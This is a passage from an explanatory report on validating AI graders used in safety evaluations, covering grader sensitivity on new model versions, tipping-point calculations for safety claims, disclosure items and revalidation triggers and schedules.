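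The grader's own replies need the same checks. Leong found that reasoning models often used up their token allowance before giving a verdict, and that the software recorded a default score for the empty reply. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to return valid scores half the time on harmless prompts, and 117 on harmful prompts with attack suffixes. A limit that works in routine testing could therefore fail on the prompts that matter most. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave scores that were inconsistent with its own written reasoning on a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. A developer could check for these inconsistencies automatically.

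### When to order labels

Missed planted failures are direct evidence that a grader is below standard, and so is disagreement that no answer key could explain. Either justifies collecting new human labels immediately. Unreadable verdicts are also a clear fault, but the developer should fix the software and grade again before paying for labels.

Changes in scores, confidence or embeddings are weaker evidence that the grader's error rate has changed, because a harmless change of style can also cause them. Labelling a small sample can usually settle whether they matter. These signals can also help choose which outputs to label, such as those least like the old model's or those on which graders disagree, but some labels should still go to randomly chosen outputs that the grader passed, in case the signals miss the new failures.

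Even if all of these signals are steady, they don't guarantee that the grader's error rate is unchanged. Suppose the grader misses failures in which the new version gives an ordinary medical answer with one dangerously wrong dose. The grader passes these answers confidently, other graders pass them too, the embeddings barely move, and the grader still catches the planted failures, which are cruder. Every signal would look the same if the answers were correct.

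## Stating what a test result supports

A developer with no labels for the new version can still report a useful result if it claims no more than the evidence supports. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. "The grader flagged 780 of 10,000 outputs" is descriptive and assumes nothing about the grader. "Fewer than 5% of this model's outputs are failures" is inferential, because it uses the grader's verdicts to estimate a rate that nobody observed. "This model is safe enough to release" is evaluative, so it also depends on whether 5% is a sensible limit and whether the definition of failure covers the harms that matter. Grader error affects the inferential claim and any evaluative claim that rests on it.

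### The premise about the grader

Developers in safety-critical industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case must state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and must make a claim about outcomes, not only about process. "We validated our grader against human labels" describes a process but leaves out how many failures the grader misses on the system in question.

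*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments connecting the evidence to the claims. One type of argument, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and needs a side-claim that the two are similar enough. A graded test substitutes the grader's verdicts for true failures. If the grader's error rates were measured on an older model's outputs, the test also substitutes those outputs for the new model's. The safety case then depends on the side-claim that the grader errs at about the same rates on both, even if that claim is left unstated.

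Goemans and colleagues' example hardly needs this premise. They argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, using exercises in which the model must find a hidden string. Software can check whether the model found it. Grading whether a reply gives real help to a criminal is much harder.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses graded replies to estimate how far a model's safeguards deter real attackers. A red team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer grades each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The developer then plots the requests each tester fulfilled against the time spent, and bases the estimate on these curves. The argument requires this evaluation to err on the side of caution, but the premises listed for that claim in the outline concern the requests,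 the safeguards, the red team and the model's behaviour, not the accuracy of the grades. If the grader recognised only half of the helpful replies, a tester who fulfilled ten requests in a week would get credit for five, and the safeguards would look stronger than they are.

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* that a safety case relying on a language-model grader is sufficient only if someone has rigorously evaluated the grader. They warn that omissions are especially hard to detect, such as a medical risk assessment that fails to mention that a patient once took a chemotherapy drug that makes high oxygen levels dangerous. They propose combining several measures and sending critical cases to a person when the evaluators disagree. That would catch some errors, but not those that all the evaluators share.

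### The tipping point

An evaluator can quantify the premise about the grader by calculating how inaccurate the grader would have to be for the claim to fail. Suppose the developer in the hidden regression example wants to claim that fewer than 5% of the new version's outputs are failures. The flag rate is 7.8%, and the false-alarm rate on the old version was 5%.

If exactly 5% of outputs were failures, the other 95% would produce false alarms amounting to 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75% of all outputs. The remaining 3.05% would be failures that the grader caught, which is 61% of the failures. In general:

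lowest sensitivity = [flag rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − limit)] / limit

The claim therefore holds only if the grader's sensitivity on the new version is above 0.61. Its measured sensitivity was 0.90 on the old version, but its true sensitivity on the new version is 0.40, so the claim is false.

The tipping point also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate on the new version | Sensitivity needed for "below 5%" |
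|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 |
| 4% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.61 |
| 6% | 0.42 |

For the same flag rate, a lower false-alarm rate means that more of the flags are real failures. Both error rates can also shift together, as they did for Li's coding graders. If sensitivity fell to 0.65 and the false-alarm rate to 4%, the same flag rate would imply a failure rate of 6.2%, even though sensitivity would still be above 0.61.

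Chance variation in the flag rate further raises the sensitivity needed. With 10,000 graded outputs, the true flag rate could plausibly be as high as 8.2%, which would require a sensitivity of about 0.70. With 1,000 outputs, the required sensitivity is about 0.89.

Showing that sensitivity is above a tipping point takes far fewer labels than showing that it hasn't changed. If the grader's true sensitivity on the new version were 0.90, testing it on 18 of that version's failures would give a 90% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 0.61, which requires catching at least 15. Establishing that sensitivity was within 10 points of the old value took about 155 failures from each model. The 18 failures must come from the new version, and finding them by random sampling at a failure rate of 3.3% would take about 545 labels.

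### A formal test of the claim

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the same conversion into a statistical test. The test converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags, then lowers the flag limit to allow for uncertainty in the flag rate and in both of the grader's error rates. The evaluator certifies the model only if its flag rate is below the lowered limit. This caps the chance of certifying a model that breaches the limit on failures, for example at 5%.

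With the running example's error rates, a 5% limit on failures becomes a 9.25% limit on flags. If the evaluator has 1,000 labels and 10,000 graded outputs, the allowance for uncertainty lowers this limit to about 8.0%. The test would then pass the new version, which has a flag rate of 7.8% but fails 8% of the time, and reject the old version, which has a flag rate of 8.4% but fails 4% of the time.

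The mistake is using the old labels. Feng and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the error rates describe the model under test. With a sensitivity of 0.40, the limit on flags would be 6.75% even before the allowance, and the new version would not pass. Feng and colleagues also show that when the grader is weak, a test on the human labels alone is more likely to certify a safe model than one that relies on the grader.

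### When the grader flags nothing

A result of no flags looks like the strongest evidence of safety, but it depends on the grader's sensitivity just as much. If a grader flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen outputs, the flag rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. (This is the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of outputs.) Since flags include every failure the grader catches, the failure rate can be at most the flag rate divided by sensitivity:

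| Sensitivity on this model | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11% |
| 0.40 | 0.25% |
| Unknown | None |

False alarms don't weaken these bounds, because they can only add flags. But if the grader raises no flags at all, something may be wrong with it. The grader in the running example should raise about 150 false alarms on 3,000 acceptable outputs, so if it raised none, the developer should suspect a fault or an unannounced update.

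*Catching One in Five*, the June 2026 study of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, reports a batch of 100 test conversations in which the automated pass/fail check flagged none. Human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The 95% interval for the share of defects the check catches runs from 0% to 14.3%. Because the interval includes zero, the absence of flags puts no upper limit on the defect rate, with or without the Rogan-Gladen correction.

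The language model behind the check had often flagged the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the cart's contents. Its scoring sheet had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. Testing the language model alone would have made the system look much more sensitive than it was, so evaluators need to measure sensitivity on the final verdict that the claim is about.

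The study covers one product, and its simulated conversations included an unusually large share of the faults the check handles worst. One analyst confirmed the 23 defects. When two people labelled 80 other conversations separately, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. The human count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

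### Bounded error rates

An evaluator who can't determine the grader's error rates exactly can give a range for each, as in the April 2026 method described earlier. Shen and colleagues take the ranges from 75% credible intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so miss the true value about a quarter of the time. They accept this to reduce the variance of the estimate, a benefit that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

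That trade-off suits an evaluator who wants the smallest average error, but someone making a safety claim needs to know how high the failure rate could be. In the running example, the old labels give 75% ranges of about 0.82 to 0.94 for sensitivity and 4.3% to 5.9% for false alarms. Together with a flag rate of 7.8%, these imply a failure rate between 2.1% and 4.5%. That whole range is below the 5% limit, but the true rate is 8%.

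More labels from the old version would narrow the range but wouldn't account for changes between versions, so the developer would have to widen it. If sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 6%, the failure rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 10.6%. The evidence would then support the claim that the failure rate is below 11%, but not that it is below 5%. Someone has to justify the wider ranges for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, and a reader who disagrees with them can redo the calculation.

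### What official guidance asks for

NAAIMES's international guidance on automated evaluation, *Best Practice* (2026), doesn't specify which model's outputs the human-labelled validation sample should represent, so an evaluator could follow it using only the old model's outputs. It does tell evaluators to check graders for bias, to keep the grader's logs alongside those of the model under test, and to record the model version, provider and settings. The guidance excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, where a change in grader error causes the most harm.

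*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers some of the same ground and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist includes naming the model used as a grader, explaining any modifications and the grading process, and stating whether the developers compared the grader with human or other automated graders. A comparison on an older model's outputs would satisfy that last item. But the checklist also includes stating what evidence would falsify the report's conclusions, and the tipping point would fit naturally there.

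Fiedler's checklist comes closest to what a reader needs. Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether they corrected the scores, whether they reused one model's labels for another, and how many labels they had. The checklist also includes each model's sensitivity, specificity and J, the difference in J, and confidence intervals and the sources of uncertainty they include. If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

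### What to disclose

For the hidden regression, a full disclosure would look like this:

| Item | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Result | 780 flags in 10,000 randomly chosen outputs of the new version |
| Grader | Model, version, prompt and date of the run |
| Validation sample | 1,000 random outputs of the old version, with the date of labelling |
| Reference labels | Who assigned them, whether they saw the grader's verdicts, and how often labellers agreed |
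| Counts | Flagged 36 of 40 failures and 48 of 960 acceptable outputs |
| Intervals | Sensitivity 0.77 to 0.96, specificity 0.93 to 0.96 |
| J for each system | 0.85 on the old version, not measured on the new one |
| Tipping point | "Below 5%" fails if sensitivity on the new version is 0.61 or lower, assuming 5% false alarms |

The dates matter because the evidence may no longer apply after the model, safeguards or grader change. The counts are also needed because a sensitivity of 0.90 could come from detecting 9 of 10 failures or 900 of 1,000.

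The developer could then write: "Fewer than 5% of outputs are failures if the grader catches more than 61% of this version's failures and wrongly flags 5% of its acceptable outputs. We measured these rates as 90% and 5% on the previous version and have not measured them on this one." Allowing for chance variation in the flag rate would raise the 61% to about 70%, which the developer should also state.

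Labelling a random sample of the new version's outputs would replace these conditions with a measurement. In a sample of 385, about 31 would be failures, giving an estimated failure rate of 8% with an interval from 5.7% to 11.2%, and the developer would have to withdraw the claim.

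## Setting revalidation triggers and frequency

No published study seems to have measured how often an AI grader needs revalidating. Researchers would need human labels on many successive model versions to compare how much grader error each schedule lets through. The nearest evidence comes from monitoring with anchors. Sunkavalli advises teams that score essays to re-score a fixed anchor set on a schedule, without saying how often, and reports that 30 to 100 human-scored anchors are enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In *Who Drifted*, Li varied how often a monitor re-scored an anchor, but measured how well this identified the cause of an alarm, not how long a validation stays good.

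A grader's error rates change when somebody changes the grader, the system it grades, the inputs or the definition of failure. With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, a grader doesn't get worse with age alone. The time since the last validation matters mainly because teams don't always notice those changes.

### Triggers and the checks they call for

The label counts below are planning figures based on the running example, not optimal values found by measurement. They assume a paired audit with an 80% chance of detecting a four-point rise in failures, and an anchor set of the 1,000 outputs that people have already labelled.

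| Trigger | Check | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Paired audit on 385 random tasks | 770, or 385 if people have already labelled the old version on those tasks |
| New system prompt, refusal training or defence that rewrites requests | The same paired audit | The same |
| New filter that only blocks | Run the filter over labelled outputs | None |
| New attack type | Label 100 flagged and 100 passed replies to the attack | 200 |
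| Updated or replaced grader | Re-grade the anchors and the latest audited outputs | None, or about 200 for a fresh human audit |
| New definition of failure | Relabel 240 anchors and the latest audited outputs | About 625 |
| Alarm from monitoring | Re-grade the anchors, then label random outputs that the grader passed | 100 |
| A week has passed | Re-grade the anchors | None |
| A quarter has passed | Compare the current version with the one from a quarter ago, and relabel some old anchors | 50 |

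A new model version needs the most labels because neither the anchors nor the old error rates show how accurately the grader scores its outputs. In the study of coding agents, all three of Li's graders scored Claude Opus 4.5 10 to 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4, but the repository's tests showed a 4-point improvement, with an interval that included zero. Evaluators should also use the audit labels to estimate the difference directly. In Li's simulated audits of web agents, using the labels only to measure J and then dividing the graded difference by J gave a typical error of about 6 points, however many tasks people labelled. With PPI++, the error fell to 1.8 points at 160 labelled tasks.

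"New version" should include changes that look minor. Two graders found a false improvement between two coding agents that differed in scaffold and settings, with no model upgrade.

A filter that only blocks replies needs fewer labels because it leaves the others unchanged, so the team can run it on known failures and count how many it blocks. In the earlier example it blocked 30 of 40, and the remaining ten would provide little information about the grader's new sensitivity. This method also fails if the team tuned the filter on those failures or if users rephrase blocked requests.

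For a new attack, the team has to label passed replies as well as flagged ones. Suppose the grader flags 300 of 1,000 replies. People label 100 of the flagged replies and find 80 failures, then label 100 of the passed replies and find 10. The grader caught about 240 failures and missed about 70, for a sensitivity of 0.77. Allowing only for chance variation in the passed sample, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.86, which is enough to show that an old figure of 0.90 no longer applies.

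When the grader changes, the team can usually reuse its labels. It can run the anchor audit described earlier on the new grader, then re-grade the latest audited outputs to see how the new grader treats the current model. For safety graders used as training rewards, Lee and colleagues propose automatically repeating the human audit, in which two people label 200 outputs, only after a full replacement. They based this rule on a single case study, and a small update isn't always safe. In Zhang and Yang's study, the grader that gave 93% of proposals the same score was a minor revision, the same size as its predecessor. Sunkavalli could not separate changes in a model from changes in the provider's serving software, so a team should treat either as a changed grader.

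Changing the definition of failure takes more work because it can make the old reference labels wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the people whose judgement the grader should reproduce write the categories and apply them independently to new cases. Their disagreements expose missing rules and conflicting interpretations. The book advises revising the rubric until people agree well enough for the decision at hand. A team can measure the grader against their labels only after that.

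### Alarms and the calendar

A monitoring alarm alone doesn't justify a full audit. If the anchors show that the grader hasn't changed, the team can label 100 random outputs that the grader passed. In the hidden regression, about 5% of the passed outputs were failures, compared with 0.4% for the old version. If the team ordered a full audit after finding three or more failures, it would have a 90% chance of ordering one in the hidden regression and a 1% chance on the old version.

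The monitor should track topics separately. In *Who Drifted*, Li simulated a mild fall in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the stronger grader scored 30% of outputs, but monitoring each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates.

Scheduled checks are meant to catch changes that nobody announces, such as a silent update by the grader's provider. Re-grading 1,000 anchors costs $1.56 at the price Li gives for the stronger grader ($0.00156 per call), so the frequency is limited by false alarms and hardly at all by cost. If nothing had changed, a daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and a weekly test would raise two or three. A team that wants daily checks should use a sequential test.

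Human labellers' standards can shift too. Having them relabel 50 old anchors each quarter, mixed in with new outputs so that they don't recognise the anchors, would reveal a large shift but not a small one.

### Calibration intervals for measuring instruments

Laboratories have to decide how often to recalibrate scales, thermometers and other instruments. The main international guideline comes from ILAC, the association of laboratory accreditation bodies, and OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology. Its Spanish edition, *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), advises against fixed intervals unless a standard or a specified method sets one. It recommends that laboratories choose the first interval by assessing the risk, calibrate new instruments more often, and adjust the interval as results come in.

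The simplest way to adjust the calibration interval is the "staircase". After each routine calibration, the laboratory keeps or lengthens the interval if the instrument's deviation is well within its limit, and shortens it otherwise. This would work poorly for graders because an audit measures their error much less precisely. A paired audit with an 80% chance of detecting a regression would miss one in five, and after a miss the team would wait even longer before the next audit. Past stability is also weaker evidence for a grader than for a thermometer, which remains the same instrument over the years, because a grader that coped with three model versions may not cope with a fourth.

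Anchors are closer to what ILAC and OIML call the "black box" method, in which a device quickly checks the instrument's critical parameters, perhaps daily, and the laboratory does a full calibration only if a check fails. ILAC and OIML rate this method as highly reliable and low-effort, but warn that the instrument may be failing on a parameter the device doesn't measure, and that the device itself may change. Anchors have the same weaknesses, since they can't reveal errors on a new model's outputs, and their labels go out of date if the definition of failure changes.

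ILAC and OIML also advise against very long intervals, because a laboratory that discovers a fault may have to withdraw many results. Similarly, a failed grader check casts doubt on every release decision since the last check that passed, so the team should keep the outputs and verdicts needed to revisit those decisions.

The comparison with instruments fails for drift, which the guideline defines as a gradual change in an instrument's readings caused by changes in the instrument, not in the thing measured. The grader in the hidden regression did not drift in this sense, because only the outputs it graded had changed. Control charts, which ILAC and OIML recommend for calculating an efficient interval from past drift, therefore can't predict when such a change will happen.

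### Clinical laboratories and medical devices

US clinical laboratories have a fixed maximum interval as well as event triggers. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Standard* on calibration, a laboratory must verify a test system's calibration at least once every six months. It must also do so after:

- a complete change of reagents, unless it can show that the change doesn't affect results
- major maintenance or the replacement of critical parts
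- an unusual trend in its control samples that it can't otherwise explain and correct

Each verification must include a minimum, a middle and a maximum value. Routine control checks generally don't count as verification, according to *Calibration and Calibration Verification*, a brochure from CMS, the agency that oversees these laboratories.

Most of these triggers have close equivalents for graders. A change of reagents resembles a new grader model or prompt, and an odd trend in the controls resembles an alarm from the anchors. The exemption is useful too, because a team could skip full revalidation if the anchors showed that a grader update made no difference.

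But no trigger on the list corresponds to a new model version, because they all concern the test system or its controls, not a change in the patients. A team that copied the six-month rule and shipped monthly could release six versions between checks.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices, which manufacturers often want to update after approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, the method for developing and validating it, and its likely benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommended including only a few specific changes and linking each one to a particular performance evaluation. A significant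 change that the plan doesn't cover or that departs from its method will probably need a new submission.

A team could copy this by writing down, before any release, which check each kind of change calls for and what result would block the release, so that it couldn't choose the check after seeing the scores. But a device maker can specify its own planned changes, while a team can't list in advance the ways a new language model will fail, and a grader's provider may change the grader without asking. FDA also reviews the device maker's plan, while a team's own plan may have no outside reviewer.

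### What AI developers and official bodies do

Graders can change between model releases. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, states that the company had refined its automated safety evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives and had updated the query sets, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A reader who compared safety figures across cards could mistake an improvement in the grader for a change in the model's safety.

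The card's safety table lists small changes, including −0.33% for image-to-text safety and +0.11% for multilingual safety. If these are percentage points, a difference of about a third of a point in the grader's false-alarm rates on two models could produce the larger change. Disclosing that the grader changed helps readers avoid one bad comparison, but they would need the grader's error rates on each model to judge changes this small.

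Google's 2025 *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* has a similar warning, but about additions and updates to capability benchmarks. Google DeepMind's newer *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card reports automated safety evaluation results and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the evaluation approach.

Official guidance implicitly favours revalidation at each release. A sample of the old model's outputs may not be representative of the new model's, so an evaluator who strictly followed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's advice on validation samples would label new outputs for every version. Without the records that the Network recommends keeping, a team can't tell whether a trigger has occurred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would add the rubric version, the threshold, the output and the human label to each record.

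### A schedule for a team that ships monthly

Suppose the developer in the running example releases a new version every month and can collect at most 2,400 labels a quarter. At three minutes per label, that is 40 hours of labeling a month.

At the start of each quarter, the team draws a panel of 385 random tasks and uses it for three monthly releases. In the first month, people label both the old and the new version's outputs on the panel. In the second and third months, they label only the new version's outputs, because they labelled the old version's the month before. This takes 1,540 labels, compared with 2,310 if the team drew new tasks for every release.

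| Use | Labels per quarter |
|---|---|
| Month 1: old and new versions on the new panel | 770 |
| Month 2: new version | 385 |
| Month 3: new version | 385 |
| Second labels on a tenth of these outputs, to measure agreement | 154 |
| Relabelling old anchors | 50 |
| One new attack type | 200 |
| Two alarms from monitoring | 200 |
| Reserve | 256 |
| Total | 2,400 |

The team also re-grades the anchors every week. If it wants to replace the grader, it should do so between releases, so that it never changes the grader and the model at the same time.

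The best time to change the definition of failure is the start of a quarter, when people have to label a new panel anyway and can use the new definition. The only extra work is relabelling 240 anchors (all 40 failures and 200 acceptable outputs), which the reserve covers. The team can retire the other anchors and replace them with outputs from later audits. The same change mid-quarter would take about 625 labels and use up the money set aside for attacks and alarms.

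Keeping one panel for the quarter also helps catch a slow decline. Suppose each of three monthly releases raises the failure rate by 1.3 points, and successive versions differ on 8% of tasks. Each monthly audit then has only about a 15% chance of detecting the rise. In the third month, the team can compare the newest version with the one in use before the quarter began, without extra labels. The chance of detecting the combined rise of about four points is about 80%, or somewhat less if those two versions differ on more tasks.

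Developers must not see the tasks in a reused panel, or they may tune the model to them. Also, if the team releases a version partly because it did well on the panel, some of that success will be luck, so the next version will tend to look slightly worse by comparison. Drawing a new panel each quarter limits both problems.

This schedule suits failure rates of a few per cent. It would usually miss a two-point rise in a single release, which would take about 1,560 tasks to detect reliably. If only one output in 1,000 were a failure, most panels would contain none. A team worried about rare, severe failures would do better to use more of its labels on replies to attacks, where failures are more common, though the grader may err differently on those replies.

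With a smaller budget, the team has to choose between speed and reliability. For about 770 labels a quarter, it could audit every release on a panel of 190 tasks, with about a 50% chance of catching a four-point rise in the month it happened. Or it could audit only the third release on 385 tasks, with an 80% chance of catching the rise, but up to two months late. The first option is better if a bad release does harm quickly and the team can withdraw it. The second is better if harm builds up slowly or a false alarm would be expensive.

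### Fixed intervals against event-driven checks

The main argument for event-driven checks is that grader error changes with releases, attacks and updates. Checks at fixed intervals use labels when nothing has changed and can miss several changes between checks. If a team releases one version in January and four in June, quarterly audits take as much effort in the first quarter as in the second.

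Fixed intervals are harder to do without, however. An event-driven rule depends on someone noticing an event and deciding that it counts, and a team under pressure to ship has a reason to call a change minor. Revalidating on fixed dates also catches silent updates and slow declines, which no single event reveals, and makes it easier to book labellers.

The US laboratory rule combines the two, which seems the better model for graders. Events should trigger human labelling of new outputs, while the calendar sets how often anchor checks run and the longest allowed gap between audits. The one-quarter limit used here is a judgement, and a team with yearly releases could reasonably choose a longer one.

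The size of the regression an audit must detect is a bigger judgement, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks. Four points is a generous allowance when the old failure rate is 4%, since the schedule then reliably detects only a doubling or worse. That would be hard to defend for failures that could injure people. A team that has published a specific claim can work backwards from the point at which the claim would fail. In the hidden regression, "below 5%" failed once sensitivity fell to 0.61, so after any change that could plausibly push sensitivity that low, the team needs new labels before it repeats the claim.

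Whoever sets the revalidation triggers and frequency should write them down before seeing any scores, and someone whose release doesn't depend on the decision should decide which changes count as minor.
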